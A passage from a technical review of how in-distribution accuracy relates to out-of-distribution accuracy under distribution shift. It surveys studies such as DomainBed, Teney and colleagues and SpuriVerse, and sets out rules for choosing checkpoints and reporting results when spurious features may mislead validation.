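Even this shift does not always produce a falling line. In an invented example, half of the ID images show a collapsed lung, 80% of those patients have a tube and no healthy patient has one. A classifier that looks only for the tube is right 90% of the time. A classifier that looks at the lung is right 85% of the time on sick and healthy patients alike, before and after the shift. Among untreated patients, the tube-based classifier labels everybody healthy. If half of them have a collapsed lung, its accuracy is 50% and the ranking reverses. If only 5%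 do, its accuracy is 95%, so it still ranks above the lung-based classifier while missing every patient who needs treatment. A count based on average accuracy would treat this second case as one where ID accuracy is a good guide.

For future benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues recommend data from natural interventions such as pandemics, which can break associations that gradual change leaves intact. A model might have learned that patients in a particular ward usually have a particular illness, and a pandemic could fill that ward with other patients. But a pandemic can also change the relation between the core features and the label, for example when a new disease causes the same cough as an existing one. A negative correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy would then no longer isolate the effect of spurious features. Researchers who use such data would have to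 check that some set of features stayed reliable.

### The results together

The table leaves out Waterbirds and other constructed datasets. The OOD metric is average accuracy over the whole OOD set unless the row gives another.

| OOD data | Models | OOD metric | Pattern | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New CIFAR-10 test set, ImageNet-V2, later satellite images | 1,060, 219 and 162 models of many kinds | average | rising, R² from 0.98 to above 0.99 | Miller and colleagues |
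| 172 pairs of image datasets | over 31,000 fine-tuned networks, nine architectures | average | rising, vertical, flat or no trend, never falling | Wenzel and colleagues |
| Chest X-rays from a fifth source | 1,800, many architectures | average | rising, R = 0.86 | Salaudeen and colleagues |
| PACS, VLCS and Terra Incognita | 2,804, 4,200 and 2,980, many architectures | average | rising, R = 0.81, 0.95 and 0.89 | Salaudeen and colleagues |
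| Camelyon17, two hospitals | 944, many architectures | average | rising, R = 0.80 and 0.99 | Salaudeen and colleagues |
| Camelyon17 | new last layers on ten pretrained copies of one network | average | falling within nearly every copy | Teney and colleagues |
| CivilComments | 710, from BERT to GPT-2 | average | rising, R = 0.98 | Salaudeen and colleagues |
| CivilComments | BERT-tiny, fine-tuned | worst group | marked trade-off | Teney and colleagues |
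| CivilComments | linear probes on BERT-tiny | worst group | very slight trade-off | Teney and colleagues |
| WildTime-arXiv | BERT-tiny, fine-tuned | average | clear trade-off | Teney and colleagues |
| Yearbook | small image network | average and worst period | mostly rising, small trade-off at the top | Teney and colleagues |
| MIMIC readmission | small model of medical codes | overall performance | mostly rising | Teney and colleagues |

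The rising rows come mainly from studies that mixed many architectures and measured average accuracy. The falling rows come from studies that followed a single kind of model through training, and some of those studies measured worst-group accuracy. Camelyon17 and CivilComments appear in both groups, so the dataset alone does not determine the direction of the trend. Other results on Camelyon17 also differ, as Miller and colleagues found no precise trend and Wenzel and colleagues found a vertical line.

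Results on wildlife photographs are almost as inconsistent. Out-of-distribution accuracy rose clearly with in-distribution accuracy on Terra Incognita, where the training images came from three camera locations, but Wenzel and colleagues saw no clear trend when they trained on one location.

### Why so many lines rise

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why Do Classifier Accuracies Show Linear Trends under Distribution Shift?*, offered an explanation under which OOD accuracy would normally rise with ID accuracy. As Teney and colleagues summarize it, individual examples are about as likely to occur in the OOD data as in the ID data, and a model rarely gets an example right that a more accurate model gets wrong.

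A short calculation shows how these conditions protect the ranking. Take two models, and let u be the share of ID examples that only the better model gets right and v the share that only the worse model gets right. The gap in ID accuracy is u − v. Suppose that the shift multiplies the frequency of every example by a factor between a and b. The gap in OOD accuracy is then at least

a × u − b × v,

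so the better model stays ahead whenever u/v is greater than b/a. If the worse model never wins on any example, v is 0 and no reweighting of the ID examples can reverse the order.

Suppose one model has 92% ID accuracy and another has 90%. Let u be the share of ID test examples that only the first model gets right, and v the share that only the second gets right. If u is 2.1% and v is 0.1%, u/v is 21. The balanced test split of Waterbirds makes mismatched photographs ten times as common (from 5% to 50%) and multiplies the frequency of matched ones by 0.53, so the ratio of these two factors, b/a, is 19. Because 21 is greater than 19, the first model stays ahead after that shift. If u is 3% and v is 1%, the ID gap is still 2 points, but u/v is only 3, so a much milder shift than Waterbirds could reverse the order. A developer can measure u and v on the ID test set, without any OOD data.

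The calculation only concerns the order of two models, and a straight line on the probit scale needs further assumptions. It also fails when the OOD data contain examples that could not have occurred in the ID data, such as slides stained by a laboratory that supplied no training images, because no finite b exists. We then have to assume that new examples behave like familiar ones. Kaplun and colleagues collected images that better models get wrong, and these violate the second condition. The explanation therefore gives conditions for expecting a rising line, but doesn't establish how often real shifts meet them.

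Experiments on tabular data, where each example is a row of attributes such as age or income, are separate evidence against frequent reversals. *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) compared models that used only causal features with models that used every available feature. The models with all the features did better on both ID and OOD data. If the non-causal features had failed after the shift, the causal-only models would be expected to do better OOD.

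This result is more relevant to real applications than results on coloured digits, but it doesn't rule out a trade-off in those tasks. In this reference, a non-causal feature is spurious only if it predicts the label less well after the shift, and many non-causal features remain reliable. Even when a feature becomes less predictive, using it can be better than ignoring it, and using it somewhat less can be better still. This happened in the earlier regression example with an OOD noise variance of 1. Comparing all features with causal features alone doesn't test this kind of reduced use.

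### Large pretrained models

Teney and colleagues doubt that larger training sets alone would remove inverse correlations, because the correlations come from biases in the training distribution, and more samples from a biased distribution have the same bias. They cite Fang and colleagues, who attributed CLIP's robustness to the distribution of its training data rather than the quantity.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* tests for such biases in vision-language models without choosing the spurious features in advance. The researchers started from the 11,225 errors that GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, made on 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images. They then had GPT-4o flag the errors that probably came from a misleading feature. It flagged 1,717, and human annotators accepted 194 of those. A typical error would be answering that it is raining when the image shows a person holding an umbrella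 in sunshine.

For each accepted error, the researchers generated ten images with the suspected feature and ten without it. They kept the question only if at least one of three models was 30 or more percentage points less accurate when the feature was present. This left 124 original questions, called anchors, or about 1% of GPT-4o's errors. That share is best read as a minimum, because an error had to pass every filter to count.

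All 15 models tested, which date from 2025 or earlier, did worse on the anchors than random guessing, which would score 40.7%. The best model scored 37.9%, while the models scored between 64.0% and 85.5% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The way the anchors were constructed makes them unusually hard, especially for GPT-4o, which scored 15.3% on them but 47.0% on the generated images with the same misleading features.

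Models that were more accurate on ordinary questions also tended to be more accurate on the generated misleading images. The correlation calculated from these scores is about R = 0.79 across the 15 models. For the anchors, the correlation is weak but still positive, at 0.17, or 0.35 without GPT-4o.

Fine-tuning gave different results. The researchers fine-tuned two of the models, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on several kinds of examples and tested them on held-out types of misleading feature.

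| Fine-tuning data | Llama, anchors | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, anchors | Qwen, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Anchors | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated misleading images and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |
| Generated misleading images | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |

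The five versions of Llama rank in exactly the opposite order on anchors as on ordinary questions. A developer who selected by accuracy on ordinary questions would keep the version without fine-tuning, which is the least accurate on anchors. Accuracy on ordinary questions and on misleading images rose together across different models but moved in opposite directions across versions of one model. ID and OOD accuracy can show the same pattern when a study pools several networks.

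Part of the loss on ordinary questions may have other causes. Fine-tuning on ordinary questions alone lowered Llama's accuracy by about 2 points. The generated images also look different from the photographs in the ordinary questions, and a model fine-tuned only on misleading images might learn to avoid the obvious answer everywhere. Gains on the anchors do not always reduce accuracy on ordinary questions. Fine-tuning on the anchors raised Qwen's accuracy on held-out anchors by 10 points and left its accuracy on ordinary questions unchanged. However, each test set has only about 25 anchors, so the estimates of these gains are imprecise.

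Fine-tuning on the generated images raised Llama's accuracy by 38.4 points on anchors and lowered it by 16.6 points on ordinary questions. It would raise overall accuracy only if misleading cases made up more than 16.6/(38.4 + 16.6), or about 30%, of the model's inputs. For Qwen the threshold is about 24%. An application with fewer misleading cases would get higher average accuracy from the original model, but users who send misleading images would get less accurate answers.

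For text classifiers, the whole-set results in the table come from small or old language models, from BERT-tiny to GPT-2, so they are weak evidence about the large models that developers now use. More recently, *Selective Tie Learning* found a trade-off in preference models by comparing training sets. Such a comparison can show that a trade-off exists for one model, but not how ID and OOD accuracy relate across many preference models. CivilComments is the only text dataset for which the table allows a comparison between kinds of study, and the result there changed with the choice of models and metric.

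### Why no base rate follows

The counts are a weak basis for estimating the probability that the next shift will reverse the ranking. Wenzel and colleagues found no falling line in 172 pairs of datasets. If the pairs were independent random draws from all shifts, a rate above about 1.7% would be implausible at the usual 95% confidence level. But the pairs come from only ten tasks, and pairs within a task share labels and often images. With ten independent draws, the same calculation would exclude only rates above about 26%.

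Teney and colleagues found some inverse pattern on three of their four further natural datasets. If the four were random draws, the estimated rate would be between about 19% and 99%. An estimate below 2% and one above 19% cannot both be right for the same quantity, so at least some of the assumptions behind them are wrong.

The datasets are not a random sample of shifts. Researchers made ImageNet-V2 by copying the original collection process as closely as they could, which favours a mild shift. People who build benchmarks for OOD generalization want a shift that hurts ordinary models, which favours a severe one. Both kinds of dataset also need a recorded attribute, such as the hospital or the year, to separate ID from OOD data, but a developer may face a change that nobody recorded. If researchers follow the audit's recommendation to prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line, the share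 of published shifts with a falling or missing trend will rise, even if shifts in deployment stay the same.

The populations of models also differ, and training more models does not remove the difference. Salaudeen and colleagues added models until one more changed the correlation by less than 1%, which took 1,010 models for VLCS and 610 for Camelyon17. This rule gives a precise correlation for the mixture of architectures and settings they sampled, but another mixture can have a different correlation. On Camelyon17, the correlation across the epochs of one fine-tuned network had the opposite sign.

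Studies also define a reversal differently. Teney and colleagues count a small decline among the best Yearbook models as an inverse pattern, but it would disappear in a correlation over a wide range of models. A classifier that misses every untreated patient can count as a success when judged by average accuracy.

The relevant rows of the table depend on the decision a developer is making. For a choice between many different architectures by average accuracy, none of the large comparisons found that higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower out-of-distribution accuracy, although several found no useful trend. For a choice between epochs or training methods for one model, the relevant evidence is the five natural datasets that Teney and colleagues studied, including Camelyon17. Four of them show a trade-off, ranging from a clear one on preprint abstracts to a small one on yearbook portraits.

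## Choosing a checkpoint when in-distribution validation may mislead

A reversal is most likely to matter when developers choose between epochs or settings of one model, which they usually do by ID accuracy. In the mixing model, suppose predictions based on the bird are right 80% of the time, while predictions based on the background are right for 95% of ID photographs and 5% of OOD ones. Suppose also that reliance on the background grows during training, from 0.1 at an early checkpoint to 0.2 at a late one. The early checkpoint has 81.5% ID accuracy and 72.5% OOD accuracy, and the late one has 83.0% and 65.0%. A developer who keeps the late checkpoint gains 1.5 percentage points of ID accuracy but loses 7.5 points of OOD accuracy.

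A validation set only estimates these accuracies. The table gives the chance that the late checkpoint scores higher when the developer tests each checkpoint on a separate random sample.

| Photographs per checkpoint | Late checkpoint wins on ID data | Late checkpoint wins on OOD data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 81% | under 0.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99% | practically never |

With 100 ID photographs, random error sometimes leads the developer to choose the model with better OOD accuracy, but with 10,000 it almost never does. More ID data makes the wrong choice more likely because it gives a more precise estimate of ID accuracy, which ranks the two checkpoints in the opposite order from OOD accuracy. A hundred OOD photographs are more useful here than any number of ID ones.

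Developers normally score all checkpoints on the same photographs, which makes the comparison even more precise. Suppose that the late checkpoint follows the background wherever the early one does, and on a further 10% of photographs, and that whether the background is misleading is independent of whether the bird is. The two checkpoints then differ on only 2.3% of ID photographs. The late one is right on 1.9% and the early one on 0.4%, or about 19 photographs against 4 in a sample of 1,000. The late checkpoint scores higher in more than 99% of such samples.

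### Early stopping in real training runs

Early stopping means ending a run, or going back to a saved epoch, once the validation score stops improving. In Teney and colleagues' plots for preprint abstracts and Waterbirds, the epochs with the best ID scores differ from those with the best OOD scores, so stopping by ID score would have kept an epoch with a lower OOD score than others in the run.

They also cite Andreassen and colleagues, who found that early in fine-tuning, a pretrained model's OOD accuracy rises faster than its ID accuracy, which puts the model above the usual line relating the two. By the end of training, the model is back on the line with other models. A developer who saves only the final epoch can't recover the earlier checkpoint.

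The best epoch depends on the method and the penalty, so the developer has to measure it rather than always stop early. In the Waterbirds runs by Sagawa and colleagues, longer training raised ERM's worst-group accuracy and lowered group DRO's.

ID validation can also mislead the choice of methods. If a method improves OOD accuracy by giving up some ID accuracy, ID validation will select the settings under which it gives up the least, and so hide its advantage. Teney and colleagues point out that the advice of Wenzel and colleagues to concentrate on ID accuracy can be right up to some epoch and wrong after it, because the trend between ID and OOD accuracy can be positive at first and negative later.

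### DomainBed's three selection rules

Many datasets contain data from several domains, or sources, such as camera locations, hospitals or drawing styles. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built the DomainBed test suite to compare nine training methods. It trains models on all domains but one and tests them on the remaining one. They treat model selection as a learning problem "at least as hard as fitting the model", because any selection rule relies on an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data. They compared three selection rules.

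- **Training-domain validation.** Hold back 20% of each training domain, pool these parts and keep the model with the best accuracy on them. This is ID validation, and it assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation.** For each setting, train once without each training domain, score each model on the domain it has not seen, and average. Then retrain with the best setting on all the training domains. This assumes that the test domain is a draw from the same population of domains.
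- **Test-domain validation, or the oracle.** Choose by accuracy on held-back data from the test domain. To limit the advantage, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed 20 looks per method, one for each setting in the search, and scored only the final checkpoint of each run.

They repeated the whole search three times with new random choices, which took 45,900 networks. The table gives OOD accuracy averaged over test domains.

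| Selection rule | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST | ERM, Terra Incognita | ERM, seven datasets | IRM, seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | 52.0% | 51.8% | 47.2% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2% | 36.3% | 46.2% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Test-domain (oracle) | 58.5% | 70.2% | 52.7% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

On Colored MNIST, whether IRM appears to beat ERM depends on the selection rule. They tie at about 52% under training-domain validation, but IRM leads by almost 12 points under the oracle. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use each of the original three environments as the test domain in turn and average the results, so the 52% includes one very low accuracy. When the colour agrees with the label in most training images but only 10% of test images, a network that relies on colour gets about 10%. In each of the other two arrangements, one training environment has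 the reversed relation, so colour is nearly useless in the pooled data, and a network that reads the digit gets at most 75%. The average of 10%, 75% and 75% is about 53%.

On Terra Incognita, the wildlife photographs, all nine methods scored 3.0 to 6.3 points higher under the oracle than under ID validation, the largest gap on any natural shift in the comparison. This result is less certain because Yu, Zhang and colleagues later saw large random fluctuations on the dataset and left it out of their own rankings. The oracle doesn't always score higher. On Office-Home, a set of pictures of household objects, ERM scored 67.1% under the oracle and 67.5% under training-domain validation. The oracle's limit of 20 looks and ban on early stopping can lower accuracy by more than access to the test data raises it.

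### When leaving a domain out works

Leave-one-domain-out validation needs no deployment data and directly tests whether a model works on a new source. Yet it did worse than plain ID validation for every method when averaged over the seven datasets. Most of the gap comes from Colored MNIST. For ERM, the average gap is 3.2 points with all seven datasets and 0.8 without Colored MNIST.

The way the coloured digits are built suggests why. If the reversed environment is the test domain, the selection rule trains on one of the two remaining environments and scores on the other. Colour predicts the label well in both, so a network that uses colour gets the best score, but then gets about 10% on the test domain. If another environment is the test domain, the remaining two include the reversed one. A network trained on either learns a relationship between colour and label that fails on the other,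 so the best score goes to settings that leave the network guessing, with about 50% accuracy. The average of 10%, 50% and 50% is 37%, close to what the two methods got.

The bird example gives a condition for the rule to succeed. In a region where the background is right at a rate r, a model with reliance w has accuracy 0.80 + (r − 0.80)w. Averaged over the held-out regions, accuracy falls with w only if the average r is below 80%. With regions at 95%, 90% and 40%, the average is 75%, and the rule picks the early checkpoint. With 95%, 90% and 70%, it is 85%, and the rule picks the late one although the background is a poor guide in one of the regions. (This treats reliance as fixed. Leaving out the 40% region would in practice also raise it, since the remaining data make the background look more reliable.)

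Ranking by the worst held-out region instead of the average would pick the early checkpoint in both cases, but the choice could then depend on one small or mislabelled region. Teney and colleagues mention a compromise, Eastwood and colleagues' Quantile Risk Minimization, which lets the developer set the level of caution between performance on a typical domain and performance on the worst one.

The rule also has practical drawbacks. With three training domains and 20 settings, it takes 60 runs before the final retraining. It is also better suited to choosing a setting than a checkpoint. The retrained model sees more data than any of the scored models, so epoch 7 of its run may not correspond to epoch 7 of theirs.

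### A small validation set with group labels

If the developer suspects a particular feature, such as the background, the ID data already contain evidence about it. The developer can label each validation photograph by whether its background matches the bird, then compute each checkpoint's accuracy separately on the matching and mismatched photographs.

| Checkpoint | ID accuracy | Background matches | Background does not match |
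|---|---|---|---|
| Early (w = 0.1) | 81.5% | 82% | 72% |
| Late (w = 0.2) | 83.0% | 84% | 64% |

Of 2,000 ID photographs, about 100 have a mismatched background. If the developer draws a separate sample of 2,000 for each checkpoint and compares accuracy over all the photographs, the late checkpoint scores higher about 89% of the time. The early checkpoint scores higher about 89% of the time if the developer uses only the mismatched photographs in those same samples, which requires background labels.

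The two scores also determine the share of matched backgrounds at which the better checkpoint changes. If a share m of the photographs in deployment is matched, the early checkpoint has accuracy 0.72 + 0.10m and the late one 0.64 + 0.20m. These are equal at m = 0.80, so the early checkpoint is the better choice if a developer expects fewer than 80% matched backgrounds, and the late one if they expect more. A developer who can estimate m doesn't have to choose between average and worst-group accuracy in the abstract.

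The method fails when the rare group is too small. At the rate in the Waterbirds training set, a validation set of 1,199 photographs would contain only 14 waterbirds on land. At 60% accuracy, the standard error for that group would be 13 percentage points. Collecting extra examples of the rare groups fixes this, and so does weighting the groups afterwards to match the mix the developer expects. The method also fails when the labels record the wrong feature. Both checkpoints could look equally good on mismatched backgrounds while one relies on a watermark that nobody labelled.

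Developers can also use group labels to retrain a model, not just to choose a checkpoint. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They tested retraining only the final classifier on balanced groups, or on balanced classes where group labels were missing, while the rest of the network kept its ERM features. Worst-group accuracy improved by 8.1 on datasets with mainly spurious correlations and by 11.9 on those with mainly unequal classes. It did not improve where some attributes were merely rare or appeared only in the test data.

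### Worst-class accuracy when group labels are missing

Yang and colleagues also studied how to choose a checkpoint when nobody has recorded the groups. Across six datasets and many training methods, they picked the checkpoint in each run where a given validation criterion was highest, then compared its worst-group accuracy on the test set with that of an oracle that picks the best checkpoint. The table shows how much worst-group accuracy two of their six criteria lose relative to the oracle, and whether they classify each dataset as having unequal classes.

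| Dataset | Unequal classes | Stopping at best worst-class accuracy | Stopping at best overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | yes | −0.4 | −30.9 |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | yes | −0.1 | −19.9 |
| CelebA (celebrity faces) | yes | −5.0 | −18.6 |
| CivilComments | yes | −3.2 | −13.7 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | no | −0.9 | −5.1 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | no | −1.5 | −1.9 |
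| Average | | −1.8 | −15.0 |

Worst-class accuracy is the model's accuracy on the label it handles worst, so measuring it requires only class labels. Averaged over the six datasets, stopping by worst-class accuracy recovers nearly everything that stopping by overall accuracy loses. Yang and colleagues also found that choosing by worst-class accuracy without group labels lost less than 2% on average compared with having those labels. They contrast this with an earlier finding by Idrissi and colleagues that choosing by average accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 20%.

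The advantage is largest on the four datasets with unequal classes, where it is between 10 and 31 points. It is about 4 points on MIMIC-CXR and 0.4 on MetaShift, where the shift is a spurious correlation and the classes are not notably unequal. Results also vary widely between runs. On CheXpert, the loss is 30.9 points, with a standard deviation of about 25.

When classes differ in size, overall accuracy and worst-class accuracy can rank checkpoints differently. Suppose that 10% of patients in a screening task are ill. Checkpoint A correctly classifies 98% of healthy patients and 40% of ill ones, while checkpoint B correctly classifies 90% and 80%. A has higher overall accuracy, 92.2% to 89.0%, because most patients are healthy, but B has higher worst-class accuracy, 80% to 40%. A model's worst-group accuracy can't exceed its worst-class accuracy on the same data, because the accuracy on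 a class is an average over its groups. A's accuracy is therefore at most 40% on some group, and the developer can reject A without knowing which group.

We can conclude much less from a high worst-class accuracy. Suppose that half the birds in the two-checkpoint example are waterbirds and that 95% of each class appears over its usual background. Both classes then have the same accuracy, 81.5% at the early checkpoint and 83.0% at the late one. Worst-class accuracy therefore equals ID accuracy, and selecting by either one gives the late checkpoint. Selecting by worst-class accuracy helps when the neglected examples are concentrated in one class, but not when each class has its own neglected minority.

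Choosing a checkpoint by its accuracy on the worst class or group can also lower precision, the share of a model's positive answers that are correct. In the screening example, 69% of the patients the first checkpoint labels ill are ill, compared with 47% for the second. Yang and colleagues found that higher worst-group accuracy went with lower worst-case precision in their trained models. If a positive result sends patients to a risky follow-up test, the checkpoint with lower worst-class accuracy might be better.

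### A few labelled examples from the deployment

Labelled examples from the setting where the model will be used remove the need to guess the shift. In the earlier table, 100 OOD photographs per checkpoint are enough to identify the early one 87% of the time, so few examples seem to be needed when the candidates differ a lot. If both checkpoints are tested on the same photographs and differ in the way described above, even 50 are enough about 98% of the time.

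OOD labels help only if the candidates differ in how much they rely on the background. If reliance ranges only from 0.18 to 0.22, the best candidate is 3 points more accurate on OOD data than the worst, compared with about 26 points if it ranges from 0 to 0.35. So the developer should first produce varied candidates by saving checkpoints from different epochs, varying the settings or adding a diversity penalty, as for a comparison of models. None of these methods needs OOD labels, so the developer can save all the labels for choosing among the candidates.

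The weakness of this approach is that chance affects scores on a small sample, and the best score is likely to be more inflated when there are more candidates. If 24 classifiers all had a true OOD accuracy of 75%, and the developer scored each on a different set of 100 photographs, the best score would be about 83% on average. Any of them would be an equally good choice, but a developer who expected 83% accuracy in use would be wrong by 8 points. To avoid this error, the developer can split the labelled OOD examples, choose a model with one part and report its accuracy on the other. If there are too few examples to split, the developer should at least shorten the list of candidates before looking at them.

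Labelled data from the new distribution is sometimes better used for training than for choosing a checkpoint. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that the easiest approach for someone who wants to classify cartoons is to collect a small labelled set of cartoons, rather than hope that a model trained on photographs will work on them. A developer with 100 labels can do little training with them, but can use them to choose well between candidate models. A developer with several thousand will probably do better by fine-tuning on most of them and validating on the rest than by choosing any model that was not trained on the new data.

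### Agreement between models as an estimate without labels

Unlabelled photographs from the deployment are usually much easier to get than labelled ones. The agreement method of Baek and colleagues measures how often pairs of models agree on ID data and on these photographs, then fits a straight line relating the two rates on the probit scale. The developer assumes that ID and OOD accuracy follow the same line and uses it to estimate each model's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy.

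This simple version can't choose a checkpoint better than ID validation does. If the fitted line rises, a model with higher ID accuracy always gets a higher OOD estimate, so the ranking doesn't change. The method can estimate the size of the drop in accuracy, but only if agreement and accuracy follow the same line.

The bird example shows that they need not. Suppose two networks trained from different seeds give the same answer about every bird, but each follows the background on its own independently chosen random set of photographs, with reliance w. They disagree when exactly one of them follows the background, which has probability 2w(1 − w), and the background indicates a different label from the bird, which has probability 23% on ID data and 77% after the reversal.

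| Reliance of both networks | Agreement, ID | Agreement, OOD | Accuracy, ID | Accuracy, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.9% | 86.1% | 81.5% | 72.5% |
| 0.2 | 92.6% | 75.4% | 83.0% | 65.0% |

From the second row to the first, agreement rises on both datasets, while ID accuracy falls and OOD accuracy rises. The line for accuracy falls, but the developer would see a rising line for agreement (the OOD disagreement is always 77/23 times the ID disagreement) and wrongly conclude that ID accuracy ranks the checkpoints correctly. Agreement on unlabelled data is therefore useful where other evidence already points to a rising accuracy line, but it does not show whether the line is reversed. *OOD-Chameleon* (Jiang and Teney, 2024) counts accuracy on the line and agreement on the line among the "restrictive heuristics" for selection.

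### Choosing a training method in advance

Jiang and Teney's own proposal, which they presented at a machine learning conference in 2025, replaces trial and error with a prediction. A small classifier, the selector, receives a description of a training set and predicts which of five training methods will suit it: ERM, group DRO, oversampling the small groups, undersampling the large ones, or an adjustment of the model's outputs that favours small groups. They built it in three steps:

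1. They resampled datasets with recorded attributes, such as CelebA and CivilComments, into many training sets with known amounts of spurious correlation, class imbalance and attribute imbalance.
2. They trained a model with each of the five methods on each training set and counted a method as suitable if its worst-group error was within 5 points of the best.
3. They trained the selector to predict the suitable methods from the strength of each imbalance, the availability of the spurious feature, the size of the training set and the number of input dimensions.

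On shifts and datasets the selector had not seen, the methods it chose gave lower worst-group error than any single method used throughout. The approach needs no OOD data because worst-group error doesn't depend on the mix of groups in deployment.

The selector depends on knowing the spurious attribute. In the main setting the training data have attribute labels, though Jiang and Teney also tried estimated ones. They say the selector isn't guaranteed to predict well for shifts unlike those in its own training data. It also picks a method, not an epoch, so the developer still needs one of the other rules to decide when to stop training.

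People more often choose methods from published rankings, but these carry over poorly when the pretrained weights change. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) ranked ten methods again with different pretrained weights. Switching from weights trained on labelled ImageNet images to weights trained without labels moved RSC from seventh to second and Fishr from third to eighth. The ranking from label-trained weights had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with the ranking from networks trained from scratch.

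Later benchmarks still choose models by ID validation. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine video, sound, text or sensor data. They tried each of nine methods with the default settings and ten random trials per dataset, and selected every setting by training-domain validation. ERM scored 65.6% in sentiment analysis, against 66.6% for the best specialized method, and 69.9% in diagnosing motor faults, against 78.2%.

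Using the same selection rule for all methods makes this comparison fair for developers who will also tune by ID accuracy. It doesn't test whether a method would do better under another rule, as IRM did on Colored MNIST. The "Oracle" in this study is trained on data from the test domain, whereas DomainBed's oracle uses such data only for selection. The gap between the methods and the Oracle's 99.9% on motor faults is therefore their total shortfall, and the share due to selection is unknown.

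### The case for staying with ID validation

Under a mild shift, every alternative to ID validation that favours low reliance on the spurious feature picks the wrong checkpoint. If the background still predicts the correct label for 85% of photographs in deployment, the late checkpoint has 81.0% OOD accuracy and the early one 80.5%. A developer who kept the early checkpoint out of caution would lose half a point under this shift and 1.5 points with no shift.

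Measured losses from ID validation are often small. Yu and colleagues divided each of two large image datasets, DomainNet and NICO++, into two groups of three domains, trained on one group and tested on the other. Choosing settings by accuracy on a single test domain instead of ID validation raised average test accuracy by 0.07 to 1.26 points. Choosing one setting for all three test domains reduced the gain to between 0.04 and 0.72 points. Yu and colleagues attribute these gains to leakage from the test data. The gains are a rough upper limit on the accuracy lost by using ID validation in those experiments, because the settings were scored on the same data used to choose them. ID validation also lost almost no accuracy on the hospital readmission task of Teney and colleagues.

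The third argument is that a developer who tunes on the test set has no independent measure of OOD accuracy left. Yu and colleagues point out that researchers can do this without noticing, for example by limiting their search in advance to settings that worked on the test domains before. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask researchers to label oracle results as such and to limit how often they evaluate on the test set, and they mention adding random noise to each reported score as another safeguard. Yu and colleagues keep ID validation in their rankings to avoid tuning on test data, though they doubt that it is the best way to select models.

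The argument about leakage applies to benchmarks, where the test domain represents unseen data. A hospital with 200 labelled images from its own scanner can use them to choose a checkpoint, as long as it keeps some out of the selection for testing.

Without any information about the deployment, ID validation remains the default, because every alternative also relies on an assumption. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz make this point about training methods, each of which assumes a kind of invariance that nobody can test in advance. But a rough estimate of how likely a shift is will often be enough to choose a checkpoint. In the two-checkpoint example, the early checkpoint is 1.5 points less accurate if the deployment resembles the ID data and 7.5 points more accurate if the backgrounds reverse, so its expected accuracy is higher when the chance of a reversal is above 1.5/(1.5 + 7.5), or one in six.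 If the shift would only make the background useless, the gain is 3 points and the chance has to be above one in three.

### A procedure for choosing

1. Before training, write down which features might stop predicting the label in deployment, and how far each could plausibly fall. If none could fall below the accuracy of the core feature, use ID validation and stop here.
2. Build the candidates as for a comparison of models, with several seeds or pretrained networks, a checkpoint at every epoch and no filtering by ID score.
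3. If labelled data from the deployment exist, divide them before looking at any score. Choose with one part, fix the metric in advance, and use the other part once, at the end.
4. Otherwise, label the suspected feature in the ID validation set, adding examples of rare combinations until each has at least 100. Compute the mix at which the preferred checkpoint changes, and compare it with the mix expected in use.
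5. If the feature is unknown but the training data come from several sources, leave out one source at a time. Read the scores source by source, since the average can hide the one source where the feature fails.
6. If there is neither a suspected feature nor a second source, use worst-class accuracy when the classes are unequal. When they are about equal it adds little, and ID validation is as good a rule as any.
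7. Weigh the ID accuracy given up against the OOD accuracy gained, using a probability for the shift. State that probability, so that others can disagree with it.
8. If every checkpoint does badly on the mismatched group, change the training instead of the selection. Teney and colleagues note that the best methods on Camelyon17 add knowledge about the task, and beat both the highest ID accuracy and the highest OOD accuracy in their own plots.

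### What to report

If a report gives only the selected checkpoint, readers can't see the alternatives. The developer should publish the ID and OOD scores of every checkpoint, in a file if there are too many for a table, along with the number of examples behind each score. For the two checkpoints, a table like this is enough.

| Score (number of photographs) | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
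|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy (10,000) | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| ID, matched background (9,500) | 82% | 84% |
| ID, mismatched background (500) | 72% | 64% |
| Worst-class accuracy, ID (10,000) | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| OOD accuracy, data not used for selection (1,000) | 72.5% | 65.0% |

The table shows which checkpoint each rule would have selected and what each choice gives up. Beside it, developers should report the selection rule and when they fixed it, how many times anyone scored models on OOD data, the range of settings and where that range came from, and the pretrained weights. Developers who had no OOD data should mark the last row as unmeasured and state the assumed shift next to it, rather than fill the row with an estimate from a trend line.

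Researchers comparing methods should report each method's OOD accuracy when it is tuned by ID validation and when it is tuned by an oracle that can check OOD accuracy a stated number of times. On Colored MNIST, comparing the two shows whether a method cannot ignore colour, or can ignore it but ends up using it when tuned by ID validation. For a single model, the equivalent figure is the OOD accuracy lost by keeping the checkpoint with the best ID score, which is 7.5 points in the table.
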